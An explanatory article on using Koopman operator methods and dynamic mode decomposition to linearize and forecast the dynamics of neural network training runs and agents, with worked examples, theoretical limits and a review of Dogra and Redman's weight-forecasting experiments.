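# Linearizing the dynamics of AI agents and training runs to forecast their behavior

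## How a nonlinear system can be described by linear equations

Koopman operator methods describe a nonlinear system with linear equations. In a linear system, doubling the starting state doubles everything that follows, and the system's eigenvalues, a short list of numbers, determine whether each pattern in it grows, dies away or oscillates. There is no equally general way to work out how a nonlinear system behaves. In 1931, the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed following measurements of the system instead of its state, because measurements always evolve by a linear rule.

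Neural networks are nonlinear both while they train and while they act, so researchers have tried Koopman methods on training runs, agents and language models. One hope is that engineers could spot a growing pattern in a fit to the early part of a run and step in before training breaks down, or before a model whose behavior has changed reaches its users.

### Training runs and agents as dynamical systems

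A dynamical system has a state x, meaning everything needed to determine the next step, and a rule F that produces the next state, x′ = F(x).

Training fits this form. In plain gradient descent, the update is w′ = w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of the network's weights, L is the loss (the error that training reduces), ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the learning rate. Here F maps the current weights to the next ones. Many optimizers also keep a running average of past slopes, so the state must include that average too. If the learning rate changes on a schedule, F changes with it, and a fit over a long stretch mixes several rules. Most runs also draw a random batch of examples at each step, so the next state is partly random. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) covers the random case by using the expected value of a measurement one step later.

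An agent and its environment form a loop in which the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, its policy picks an action, and the action helps determine the environment's next state. If the policy is fixed, the environment and the agent's memory together form one system, x′ = F(x). Alternatively, one can treat the action as an outside input u and write x′ = F(x, u), which separates the environment from the policy acting in it.

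### The Koopman operator

An observable is any quantity g(x) that one can compute from the state: the loss, a single weight, an agent's distance from its goal. The Koopman operator K turns each observable into its value one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

For any two observables g and h and any numbers a and b,

K(ag + bh)(x) = (ag + bh)(F(x))
= a·g(F(x)) + b·h(F(x)) = a(Kg)(x) + b(Kh)(x)

which is the definition of linearity. F sits inside the brackets throughout, and nothing in the two lines depends on its form. The operator is linear in the measurements, which one can add and scale; the states still move as nonlinearly as before. There is a price. Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021), in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, describe the step as a trade of a finite list of state variables for an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

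Sometimes a few functions are enough. Mezić and colleagues use a small system that, without its control input, reads

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂²
x₂′ = 0.9x₂

The square makes it nonlinear. Now add x₂² as a third measurement. Since x₂ shrinks by a factor of 0.9, its square shrinks by 0.81, and the three measurements z = (x₁, x₂, x₂²) obey

z₁′ = z₁ + z₃
z₂′ = 0.9z₂
z₃′ = 0.81z₃

These equations are linear, and they are exact.

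The most useful observables are the eigenfunctions, which each step multiplies by a constant λ, the Koopman eigenvalue: φ(F(x)) = λφ(x). In the example, x₂ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9, and x₂² is one with eigenvalue 0.81. The third is x₁ + x₂²/0.19, which has eigenvalue 1 and so never changes. As x₂² shows, the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. A long list of fitted eigenvalues may therefore contain only a few independent rates.

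If a set of measurements g is a combination of eigenfunctions, its whole future follows:

g(xₙ) = λ₁ⁿφ₁(x₀)v₁ + λ₂ⁿφ₂(x₀)v₂ + …

Here λⱼ determines how fast the j-th pattern grows, decays or oscillates, and φⱼ(x₀) is the pattern's initial strength. The vector vⱼ, called the Koopman mode, gives the pattern's contribution to each measured quantity. If the example starts from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, then x₁ = 5.26 − 5.26 × 0.81ⁿ after n steps, so x₁ rises from zero and levels off at 5.26.

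Not every system has such an expansion. *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* (Berger and Jungers, 2026) points out that a system may have too few eigenfunctions, or none. Chaotic systems typically have a continuous band of frequencies instead of separate eigenvalues.

### How to read an eigenvalue

For a real eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1, a disturbance halves every ln 2/|ln λ| steps, which is about 6.6 steps for 0.9 and 69 for 0.99. For an eigenvalue above 1, the same formula gives the doubling time, which is about 14 steps for 1.05. If the eigenvalue is negative, the disturbance changes sign at every step. Complex eigenvalues describe oscillations and come in pairs for real-valued data. For example, the pair 0.95 ± 0.3i has magnitude 0.996 and an angle of 0.306 radians, so the oscillation repeats about every 20.5 steps and its amplitude halves about every 184 steps.

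A mode's stability depends only on the size of its eigenvalue λ. The mode decays if λ lies inside the unit circle, the set of complex numbers of size 1, and grows if λ lies outside it. Gradient descent on a single weight w can produce either result. If the loss is hw²/2, where h is the curvature, and the learning rate is η, each step changes the weight to w′ = (1 − ηh)w, so the eigenvalue is 1 − ηh. At a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 gives an eigenvalue of 0.9, and the weight shrinks toward its target of 0. A curvature of 20.5 gives −1.05, and the weight overshoots the target by more at each step.

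Small errors matter most near the unit circle. An eigenvalue of 0.99 halves a disturbance in 69 steps and one of 1.01 doubles it in 70, so an error of 0.02 in the estimate can make a failing run look healthy, or the reverse. A fitted eigenvalue applies to the interval between two snapshots, so if an engineer saves weights every 100 steps, a value of 0.9 means that a disturbance halves in about 660 training steps. Widely spaced snapshots can also hide fast oscillations. In data from every second step, the eigenvalue of −1.05 above becomes 1.10, and the disturbance still grows but no longer appears to alternate in sign.

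Berger and Jungers cite a result about eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1. If such an eigenfunction is continuous at a stable resting state, it has the same value across that state's whole basin of attraction, the set of starting points that end up there. When a system has two possible end states, an eigenfunction of this kind can sort starting points by the state they reach.

### Dynamic mode decomposition

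In practice, researchers have recordings of a system but not its operator. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the standard way to estimate the operator's eigenvalues from those recordings. For example, a network might have a million weights, with 101 copies saved at even intervals during training. Brunton and colleagues describe the DMD procedure as follows.

1. Write each saved copy as a column of a million numbers, a snapshot.
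2. Build two matrices. X holds snapshots 1 to 100 and X′ holds snapshots 2 to 101, so each column of X′ is the successor of the same column of X. A later version of the method needs only such pairs, which may come from several runs.
3. Look for the matrix A that makes AX as close as possible to X′ in the least-squares sense. The solution is A = X′X⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a stand-in for the inverse that exists even when a matrix is not square. This A would have a trillion entries, so the algorithm never writes it out.
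4. Factor X by the singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ, which ranks directions in weight space by how much of the data's variation lies along them. Keep the r strongest and drop the rest. What remains of A is a small r-by-r matrix, Ã = UᵣᵀX′VᵣΣᵣ⁻¹.
5. Compute the eigenvalues λⱼ of Ã and its eigenvectors W. The products Φ = X′VᵣΣᵣ⁻¹W are the modes, each a pattern across all million weights.
6. To forecast, find the amplitudes b = Φ⁺x₁ that best reproduce the first snapshot from the modes. Snapshot k is then approximately the sum of the terms φⱼλⱼᵏ⁻¹bⱼ, where φⱼ is the j-th column of Φ, and k can run past the end of the data.

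Step 4 requires a judgment about which singular values to keep. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025) keeps those that exceed a set fraction of the largest one. They warn that this choice is delicate, and that with nearly redundant data the fitted matrix may depend on the software. Their version of DMD also returns a residual for each eigenvalue, which measures how far the fitted mode is from simply being multiplied by that eigenvalue at each time step.

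When a network provides far more measurements than snapshots, such as a million measurements in each of a hundred snapshots, many matrices fit the data equally well, and the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest norm. If the snapshots are linearly independent and the fit involves no truncation, that matrix reproduces every snapshot exactly, whatever the true dynamics. A close fit to these snapshots is therefore no evidence that the matrix describes them correctly, and it can be tested only on snapshots held out of the fit.

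Even a fit with few variables can give a wrong long-term forecast. Running DMD on x₁ and x₂ with four snapshots of the example system, again starting from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, gives eigenvalues of 0.915 and 0.9. The fitted matrix reproduces each recorded step of x₁ to within 0.2 percent. But because both eigenvalues are below 1, the forecast for x₁ eventually falls back to zero, while the real x₁ stays near 5.26.

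### Dictionaries, delays and inputs

The missing observable is x₂². Extended DMD runs the same least-squares fit on a dictionary, a list of observables that may include nonlinear functions of the state. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014) introduced the method in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* and stressed that it needs only snapshot pairs and the dictionary, not the system's equations. With x₂² in the dictionary, the same four snapshots give the exact values 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

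For a real system, the right functions are unknown. Common choices are polynomials, sines and cosines, bumps centered on data points, or functions that a neural network learns. The chosen set is called a dictionary, and enlarging it can make predictions worse. In one example from Mezić and colleagues, adding a single squared term raises the worst-case one-step error from 4.8 to 82.3 percent. They also fitted three dictionaries to the Duffing oscillator, a model of a particle that can come to rest in either of two wells. The polynomial dictionary had the lowest average one-step error, but its long-run predictions were poor.

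Delay coordinates help when part of the state is out of view. The idea is to stack several past values of a measurement into one vector and treat that as the state. Suppose that only x₁ is visible in the example. One value of x₁ does not determine the next, since x₂ is missing. Two values do, because along every path of the system

x₁(n+2) = 1.81x₁(n+1) − 0.81x₁(n)

and a DMD fit to pairs of successive values finds the eigenvalues 1 and 0.81 without any measurement of x₂. It does not find 0.9, which never shows up in x₁. For someone who watches only a loss curve this is both the attraction and the limit: delays can recover hidden variables, but only those that leave a mark on the curve.

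Chaotic systems are harder to describe with linear equations. Brunton and colleagues report a delay model of the Lorenz system, a three-variable model that jumps irregularly between two lobes. A linear fit worked well for all the leading delay coordinates except the last, which they had to feed in as an outside force. Rare bursts of that force corresponded to the jumps between lobes, so the linear model could not produce the jumps without it.

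A control input adds one term to the fit, z′ = Az + Bu, where z is the vector of observables and u is the input. The regression then estimates A and B together from records of state, input and next state. Mezić and colleagues' full example has an input, x₁′ = x₁ + x₂² + u, and fits this form exactly, with B = (1, 0, 0). A describes the environment under no action, so one can then work out what a given policy would do to it. The policy u = −0.5x₁ moves the eigenvalue 1 to 0.5 and brings x₁ back to zero, while u = 0.05x₁ moves the same eigenvalue to 1.05 and makes x₁ diverge.

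Regression can separate A from B only if the data contain inputs that the state does not determine. If the recorded policy was always u = −0.5x₁, the columns for u and x₁ are multiples of each other, and regression cannot separate their effects. The form also assumes that inputs add to the dynamics, which is exact only for systems with a particular structure. A wrong assumption about inputs can cause large control errors. In a simulation, Mezić and colleagues used four kinds of Koopman fit to build controllers for an electric motor with a strongly nonlinear response to its input. Three had tracking errors between 32 and 59. The fourth, which let the input multiply the observables, had an error of 28,087 because the feedback loop amplified its misfit at every round. An agent that keeps acting on its own results forms the same kind of feedback loop.

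### Linearizing around a single point

Engineers have a much older way to get linear equations. They choose a resting point, compute the slopes of F there and ignore everything of higher order. At the origin of the example the term x₂² drops out and leaves x₁′ = x₁, so the model predicts that x₁ never moves. The forecasts of x₁ from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 compare like this:

| Step | True value | Linearized at the origin | DMD on x₁ and x₂ | Extended DMD with x₂² |
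|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.47 | 0 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.62 |
| 50 | 5.26 | 0 | 0.44 | 5.26 |

The old method's eigenvalues, 1 and 0.9, are correct, and 0.81 is 0.9 squared. More generally, according to Mezić and colleagues, if a system settles to a fixed point, the linearization there determines all of its Koopman eigenvalues. The Koopman description adds coordinates in which the same rates hold far from the fixed point, in favorable cases across the whole basin of attraction. It also doesn't require knowing where the fixed point is, which makes it suitable for a training run that has not yet reached it.

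The rates may not hold outside the basin. The Duffing oscillator has three resting points, one in each well and an unstable one between them, and each has its own linearization. Mezić and colleagues used the sign of a fitted eigenfunction with eigenvalue close to 1 to map which starting points lead to which well. Three different dictionaries gave highly similar maps, but reliable results required 10,000 samples and dictionaries of up to 600 functions for a system with two variables. A training run has vastly more variables and usually far fewer snapshots.

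### From mechanics to machine learning

Koopman's 1931 paper dealt with Hamiltonian systems, the frictionless systems of classical mechanics. A year later, he and John von Neumann extended the theory to continuous spectra. Von Neumann and George Birkhoff used it in their proofs of the ergodic theorem, which relates averages over time to averages over states. Igor Mezić introduced the expansion into modes in 2005, while extending the theory to systems with friction. Peter Schmid and Jörn Sesterhenn separately developed DMD to find patterns in fluid flow data. In 2009, Clarence Rowley, Mezić and others showed that DMD approximates Koopman modes, which justified its use on nonlinear systems. Extended DMD appeared as a preprint in 2014 and in a journal in 2015.

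The 2026 survey by Mezić and colleagues accompanies a tutorial at a control-engineering conference and mostly concerns the control of physical systems. One subsection covers uses of Koopman theory in machine learning. Some studies use it to shorten the many-step sampling of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Others treat training as a trajectory through weight space, either to find weights the network doesn't need or to test whether two training procedures are equivalent. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers have used the Koopman operator to simplify the equation for the long-run value of an action and to enlarge fixed sets of training data. These methods save computation, add data or explain training after the fact, but none forecasts problems. The survey's outlook lists large models for language, vision and planning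 as future applications.

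## A small network whose training can be linearized exactly

For one very simple kind of network, a reciprocal is enough to make training linear. Nobody knows which observables would do this for most networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity between layers. Such a network multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, so it can represent only linear functions. Its training is still nonlinear, because gradient descent changes both matrices and the output depends on their product. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) still uses these networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

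### From two matrices to one equation

The training data contain correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits these into separate features, each with a strength s. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, that the learning rate is small enough for the steps to blend into a smooth curve, and that the initial weights keep the features from interacting. Two numbers then describe each feature: the strength a of the weights leading into the hidden layer and the strength b of the weights leading out. If t is the number of training steps times the learning rate,

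da/dt = b(s − ab)
db/dt = a(s − ab)

The product u = ab measures how strongly the network expresses the feature. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Training has two resting points, u = 0 and u = s. Near zero, u grows at a rate proportional to its size, so a feature that starts weak stays weak for a long time. If s = 1 and u starts at 0.001, the solution is u = 1/(1 + 999e⁻²ᵗ). It is only 0.05 at t = 2, passes one half at t = 3.45 and reaches 0.957 at t = 5. At a learning rate of 0.001, u reaches one half after about 3,450 steps.

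A network finishes learning stronger features sooner, so training on several features can go through several plateaus. On a task with 32 input patterns, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula roughly matched the training of linear networks started from small random weights. It also roughly matched a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, though they expected that match to depend on the task.

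Now take y = 1/u. By the chain rule,

dy/dt = −(1/u²) · 2u(s − u) = −2sy + 2

The right-hand side contains only y and a constant, so the dynamics are exactly linear in the dictionary {1, 1/u}. For s = 1 and snapshots 0.1 apart, the rule from one snapshot to the next is y′ = 0.819y + 0.181. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.819, and the eigenfunction for 0.819 is 1/u − 1.

Neither eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle, and neither changes when u rises suddenly. In these coordinates, y decays smoothly from 1,000 to 1, and the sudden rise in u happens as y passes through 2. An engineer who waited for an eigenvalue to cross the unit circle would get no warning of the rise. To get one, the engineer would have to run the fitted model forward and convert y back into u.

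### Forecasts from the plateau

Suppose the engineer has only the first six values of u, from t = 0 to t = 0.5, and fits u by itself. DMD gives an eigenvalue of 1.221, which is nearly the correct early growth factor. But a single growing mode never levels off, so the forecast for t = 5 is about 22.

Adding u² to the dictionary seems a natural fix. For small u, the exact one-step rule is close to u′ = 1.221u − 0.270u², and u² grows by a factor of 1.492 per step. The table uses these coefficients for the dictionary with u and u², and the six-value fit for the dictionary with u alone.

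| t | True u, and forecast from {1, 1/u} | Forecast from u | Forecast from u and u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.9 | −5.9 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 22 | −463 |

The extra function improves the forecast up to t = 3 and then makes it far worse, partly because the model treats u and u² as independent quantities. After enough steps, the predicted "u²" is no longer the square of the predicted u. Mezić and colleagues describe a remedy called reprojection, which recovers the state from the forecast every few steps and recomputes the dictionary from it. Reprojecting at every step here, with the same coefficients, gives a forecast that levels off at a reasonable 0.82. However, this makes the forecast nonlinear again, so the eigenvalues 1.221 and 1.492 no longer determine its path.

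### How exact the measurements must be

With the right dictionary, perfect data give a perfect forecast. The constant 0.181 sets the final level, since without it y decays to zero and u grows forever. At the first step, however, the constant is added to a value of 819 and makes up 0.02 percent of the total, so an error of 0.02 percent in u can hide it.

Three successive values of u are enough to solve for both coefficients. If the middle value is 0.02 percent too high, the fit predicts a final level of 0.11 instead of 1. If it is 0.02 percent too low, the predicted u goes to infinity at about t = 2.5, well before the real feature is half learned. More snapshots would average out some of the error.

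Waiting also helps, because the constant's share of each new value of y is 0.18 times u, which has grown to about 1 percent by t = 2. But by then, more than half of the time to the halfway point has passed.

Estimating s directly from the equation du/dt = 2u(s − u) is simpler and works much better here, because s is the only unknown and equals half the early growth rate. An error of 0.02 percent in one of the first two values shifts the predicted final level by only about 0.1 percent. The general linear fit is fragile because it has to learn the constant from data in which the constant hardly matters. For a real network, however, such an equation is usually not available.

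### Two resting points and one linear system

The observable 1/u is infinite at u = 0, the resting point near which training starts. Another eigenfunction, u/(1 − u), grows by a factor of 1.221 per step and is finite at u = 0 but infinite at u = 1. We can write u as a series in powers of either one. The series for the growing eigenfunction converges only while u is below one half, and the series for the other converges only once u is above one half. This is why adding u² to a fit from the plateau could not extend the forecast through the rise.

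No other choice of eigenfunction avoids the problem. Suppose φ is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends, and has eigenvalue λ. At a resting point φ = λφ, so φ is zero at both ends unless λ = 1. If |λ| < 1, φ grows without limit as we follow a run backward toward u = 0, but continuity requires it to approach zero there. If |λ| > 1, the same contradiction appears as the run goes forward to u = 1. If |λ| = 1 but λ ≠ 1, the size of φ stays fixed along the run, so φ can approach zero only if it is zero throughout. That leaves λ = 1, whose eigenfunctions are constants.

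Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, proved a general version for systems that run in continuous time. A limit set is whatever a trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a resting point, a cycle or a chaotic attractor. Their theorem concerns a region in which a path joins any two points and which no trajectory leaves, and it assumes the following:

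- Every trajectory stays within a compact part of the region, so it neither escapes to infinity nor creeps toward a missing boundary point.
- The region contains at most countably many limit sets.
- A continuous map carries the system into a finite-dimensional linear system. (The theorem also covers some nonlinear targets.)

The map must then send all the limit sets to the same place. If there are two or more, they are indistinguishable in the linear system, so no one can recover the original state from it.

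Two of the paper's examples have the same dynamics as this network. The equation dx/dt = x² − 1 becomes the equation for u with s = 1 if x = 1 − 2u, and dx/dt = x − x³ is the equation for the single weight strength a when a = b. For both, Liu and colleagues give a linearizing map that amounts to 1/u − 1, up to sign, and fails when the region includes the second resting point.

The theorem's assumptions matter because researchers had long repeated a simpler, false claim that a system with several isolated resting points cannot fit smoothly inside a linear system. In *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (2023), Arathoon and Kvalheim constructed smooth counterexamples in any dimension above one. Liu and colleagues explain that their own theorem does not cover the two-dimensional counterexample because some of its trajectories are unbounded.

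The full weight space of the small network also violates an assumption of the theorem, because every pair with ab = s is a resting point and there are uncountably many such pairs. But any map that linearizes the whole space would also linearize the line a = b, where the theorem applies. So no continuous one-to-one map can linearize a region that contains the balanced path from zero to the learned feature.

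Fitting the map from data does not avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues proved that any given continuous map that separates two limit sets will fail to fit the data exactly once the snapshots are close enough together and cover the region densely enough. A good approximate fit is still possible, but the theorem does not quantify how good it can be.

The usual response is to fit a separate linear model to each basin. This works well once a run has settled into a basin, but less well on the plateau, where the run is near one resting point and the forecast is about another.

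Another option is to let a neural network learn the dictionary, so that nobody has to think of 1/u in advance. But Berger and Jungers point out that if training minimizes only the prediction error, the learned observables tend to collapse into a few redundant ones, or all become zero, which is easy to predict. Most methods prevent this by requiring that the observables suffice to reconstruct the state. The number of observables then grows with the size of the state, so a network with a million weights needs a great many. Berger and Jungers instead apply the operator repeatedly to a small set of learned functions, so that the longest-lasting patterns come to dominate. Neither approach supplies information missing from the plateau, where, up to t = 0.5, u alone and the pair {1, 1/u} predict the next value of u almost equally well.

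### Chaos and continuous spectra

The small network converges, but an agent that keeps acting in a changing environment may never do so, and if its dynamics are chaotic, they may have no useful eigenvalues. Colbrook and colleagues give the Lorenz system as an example. On its attractor, the only Koopman eigenvalue is 1, the only eigenfunction is a constant, and the rest of the spectrum is continuous.

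A fit still returns a list of eigenvalues. Colbrook and colleagues used 250 delays of each of the three Lorenz variables and 100,000 snapshots, and found patterns that were nearly eigenfunctions. If a pattern misses the exact relation by a relative amount ε per step, the error after n steps is roughly nε, so the pattern can be useful for about 1/ε steps, which may be enough for a short forecast.

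Stability is harder to judge. Suppose a delay fit uses one measurement from a system whose motion on its attractor never dies away, and no finite set of delays captures that motion exactly. With unlimited data and no truncation, all the fit's eigenvalues then lie strictly inside the unit circle and approach it only as the number of delays increases. An engineer could easily conclude that the system is settling down when it is not.

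Su, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *KoopGen*, responded by letting the linear operator change with the state. They tested this on a pendulum and three chaotic systems, two of them high-dimensional, and reported lower forecast errors than with a fixed operator on all four. Such a model may well forecast better, but it doesn't have one set of eigenvalues for the whole system, so the simple stability test that made Koopman methods attractive no longer applies.

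### Eigenvalues that do not belong to the system

Even without chaos, many fitted eigenvalues can be artifacts of the finite dictionary. One step of the dynamics usually turns a function in the dictionary into one outside it, and the fit replaces that new function with the nearest combination of dictionary functions. The resulting false eigenvalues are called spectral pollution.

The true spectrum of a frictionless Duffing oscillator lies entirely on the unit circle, because nothing in the system grows or decays. Colbrook and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 50 bump-shaped functions to 20,000 snapshot pairs from this oscillator, and most of the resulting eigenvalues were spurious. Neither a larger dictionary nor more data fixes this.

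Their remedy is to compute a residual for each candidate eigenvalue λ and eigenfunction g:

residual = ‖Kg − λg‖ / ‖g‖

where the bars denote an average size over the sampled states. The calculation needs one extra matrix, built from the same snapshots, and costs no more than the fit. One then discards the candidates with large residuals. With enough data this removes the false eigenvalues, though it cannot restore true ones that the fit missed.

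The residual measures the error only on the states in the data. In the small network, the six-value fit to u alone has a residual of about 0.0001, which would pass almost any threshold, yet by the halfway point its forecast is twice the true value. The exact dictionary has a residual of zero, but measurement errors of 0.02 percent would make the two hard to tell apart.

*Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) presents families of systems for which no algorithm can always converge to the correct spectral properties, even with exact data, and no randomized algorithm can do so with probability above 2/3. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024) ranks such problems by how many successive limits they require, such as first unlimited data and then an unlimited dictionary. These are worst cases,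 and many systems are easier. But with one finite recording, an eigenvalue that stops changing as the dictionary grows may still be wrong.

### More weights than snapshots

The residual check in its simplest form is useless for a fit to 101 saved copies of a million weights, because such a fit can reproduce every recorded step. Colbrook (2024), in *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, pointed out that the residuals vanish when there are no more snapshots than dictionary functions, even for spurious eigenvalues.

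The older solution is to split the data. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) used 500 snapshots of a fluid flow to choose the dictionary and 1,000 later snapshots to check it. Two dictionaries, one linear and one nonlinear, gave completely different results for the twentieth mode, and the residuals supported the nonlinear one. Colbrook later derived a different residual that makes the split unnecessary. It comes from a second least-squares problem with the roles of the data reversed.

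The fluid flow repeats itself, so its later snapshots resemble earlier ones, whereas a training run does not usually return to its old weights. Holding out the run's last snapshots is a harder and more relevant test, but waiting for each one shortens the warning the engineer gets.

### Random batches

With random batches, the Koopman operator gives only expected values, and an average may not match any single run. For example, if chance leaves one copy of the small network at u = 0.0005 and another at u = 0.002, u reaches one half at t = 3.80 in the first and t = 3.11 in the second. The average of the two curves rises more gradually than either.

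*Beyond expectations* (Colbrook, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a noisy oscillator. Two of its eigenfunctions oscillate at the same frequency, and the fit captures both almost perfectly. Individual runs stay close to the expected path of one eigenfunction but stray far from that of the other. The eigenvalue's angle, which sets the frequency, does not reveal this difference.

Randomness also spoils the usual residual. According to *Beyond expectations*, for a candidate g and λ,

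average of ‖g(x′) − λg(x)‖² = ‖Kg − λg‖² + variance of g(x′)

A large value may thus result from a bad model or just a noisy system. Separating the two requires two independent next states from the same starting state. These are hard to get for a climate or a brain, but easy to get in training, by loading a saved copy and running the next interval again with different batches. This roughly doubles the computation over those intervals.

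Measurement errors cause a different problem by shrinking the estimated eigenvalues. The weights in a saved copy are exact, but an engineer may estimate the loss from a small sample of examples. In a DMD fit to one variable, independent errors of 20 percent of the signal's size divide the estimated eigenvalue by about 1.04, so a growing mode with an eigenvalue of 1.03 appears to decay with an eigenvalue of 0.99. *Beyond expectations* cites several corrections for this bias.

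Taking the reciprocal makes noise in u more harmful, because errors that average to zero in u still raise the average of 1/u. If u is equally likely to be 10 percent above or below 0.001, the average of 1/u is about 1,010 instead of 1,000. This error of 10 is more than fifty times the constant that determines where the feature ends up.

### Changing the learning rate

Each training step advances time in the small network by the learning rate, so a learning rate schedule changes the fitted eigenvalue even if nothing else changes. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a snapshot every 100 steps, the decaying eigenvalue is 0.819. Halving the learning rate raises it to 0.905. The run would then seem to be losing stability to someone who did not know about the schedule.

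Measuring time by the sum of the learning rates so far keeps this network's eigenvalue constant when the learning rate changes, provided the steps are small. In the one-weight example with curvature 20.5, halving a learning rate of 0.1 moves the eigenvalue from −1.05 to −0.025, so a diverging run becomes one that settles almost at once. Rescaling time cannot reproduce that change. It also doesn't help near the edge of stability, where steps are about as large as the curvature allows.

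A fit can include the learning rate η as an input instead. In the small network, one training step is approximately

y′ = y + η(2 − 2sy)

which contains the product of η and y, so a model that simply adds the input's effect cannot represent it. The model needs terms in which the input multiplies the observables, and the data must include several learning rates.

Otherwise, one can refit in short windows during which the learning rate hardly changes. This is the most practical option for a large run because it also accommodates other slow changes in the rule. But a short window contains fewer snapshots, and early on the plateau even a small error in u can make the constant that sets the final level undetectable.

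## Forecasting a network's weights to skip training steps

The first people to fit linear models to training runs mostly wanted to save computing time. If a fit to the recent weights predicts where they will be many steps later, an engineer can load the predicted weights into the network and skip the steps in between. Akshunna Dogra called this Koopman training in *Dynamical Systems and Neural Networks* (2020) and expected it to work best once the weights had entered the basin of attraction of a resting point. These attempts also measured how far ahead a linear fit can predict a network's weights, and any warning based on such a fit depends on that range.

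### One small matrix per node

*Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* (Dogra and Redman, 2020) was the first paper to try forecasting the weights of working networks with Koopman methods. Its only observables were the weights, so the method is ordinary DMD without a nonlinear dictionary. The main obstacle was the size of the matrix that maps the current weights to later ones. A network with n layers of n nodes has about n³ weights, so a matrix that updates them all together has about n⁶ entries. For n = 10, that is about a million entries for a thousand weights.

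Dogra and Redman instead gave each node its own matrix, which predicts only the weights and the bias (an added constant) leading into that node. For n = 10, this means about 100 matrices of 100 entries each. A forecast step takes on the order of n⁴ operations. An ordinary training step takes at least jn³, where j is the number of examples in the batch, so forecasting takes less computation when the batch is much larger than the number of inputs to a node. They also considered one matrix per layer, which takes more computation, and one number per weight, which takes less but can only make each weight grow or shrink exponentially.

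Node matrices ignore the influence of one node's weights on another's. To justify this, Dogra and Redman cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system near a suitable resting point behaves like a linear one after a change of coordinates. But every variable in a linear system can still affect every other, so treating nodes separately is an additional assumption, as they acknowledge.

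Dogra and Redman tested the method on two small networks, with 25 random initializations for each optimizer. One network learns to solve differential equations and has layers of 1, 10, 10 and 2 nodes, or about 150 weights and biases. They trained it on the same batch at every step, so its training had no randomness. After 45,000 of the planned 60,000 steps, they fitted the matrices to the last 10,000 steps and forecast from there. They fitted each matrix to thousands of snapshots of at most 11 numbers each, which avoided the problem of having more weights than snapshots.

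The other network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and was trained on random batches of 64 images. It has 784 inputs, so each node in its first layer has 784 weights and one bias. Dogra and Redman split these 785 parameters into five groups of 157. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Dogra and Redman fitted the matrices to epochs 3 through 5, about 2,800 steps, and forecast the next two epochs, about 1,900 steps.

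| Network | Optimizer | Runs in which the forecast lowered the loss | Optimizer steps matched per forecast step (median) | Speedup during the forecast (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solver | Adam | 84% | 0.85 | 98× |
| Equation solver | Adagrad | 92% | 1.00 | 132× |
| Equation solver | Adadelta | 100% | 1.00 | 141× |
| Digit classifier | Adadelta | 100% | 0.97 | 15× |

A value of 1.00 in the fourth column means that the forecast reached the same loss as the optimizer did in the same number of steps. For the equation solver with Adadelta, the median error in a forecast weight was 0.44 percent of the distance the weight had moved, but this figure covers only the ten networks with the smallest average error.

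However, Dogra and Redman observed that by step 45,000 most weights in these runs were moving in nearly straight lines. Extending each line would take even less computation than DMD and might have worked as well, but they compared their forecasts only with the optimizers. The digit classifier is a harder test because its weights followed curved paths, and the forecasts tracked the general trends. It has no comparable error figure because random batches would make two copies of the network drift apart even without forecasting.

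### What the speedup counts

The paper's headline speedup of more than ten times compares the computing time of the forecast steps with the time the optimizer needs to reach the same loss. It excludes all the ordinary training that came before, and Dogra and Redman do not say whether it includes the time spent fitting the matrices.

The speedup over a whole run is much smaller. If forecasting the last 15,000 of 60,000 steps took no time, the run would be 1.33 times as fast. For the digit classifier, forecasting two epochs instantly after training for five would make the run 1.4 times as fast. A larger speedup would require forecasting from an earlier point in training, where Dogra and Redman expected node matrices to be less adequate.

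They chose the fitting window in advance and used the same one for every run of a network. They suggested that it might be better to start the forecast once all the fitted eigenvalues lie on the unit circle, as a sign that the weights have reached a basin of attraction. But weights still approaching a minimum have eigenvalues inside the circle, so a strict version of this test would start the forecast only when the weights have almost stopped changing.

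The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper, although its four reviewers disagreed. According to the published meta-review, one recommended rejection, another rated it marginally below the acceptance bar, a third lowered a high score to marginally above the bar, and the fourth raised their score to acceptance. The meta-reviewer considered the work a first step that needed more experiments and clearer writing, but thought the approach's potential outweighed these weaknesses.

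### An early claim about bad starts

Two other groups worked on the same idea in 2020. Tano, Portwood and Ragusa, in *Accelerating training in artificial neural networks with dynamic mode decomposition*, also used DMD forecasts to train networks. Dogra and Redman point out that this did not reduce the computation needed for training by much.

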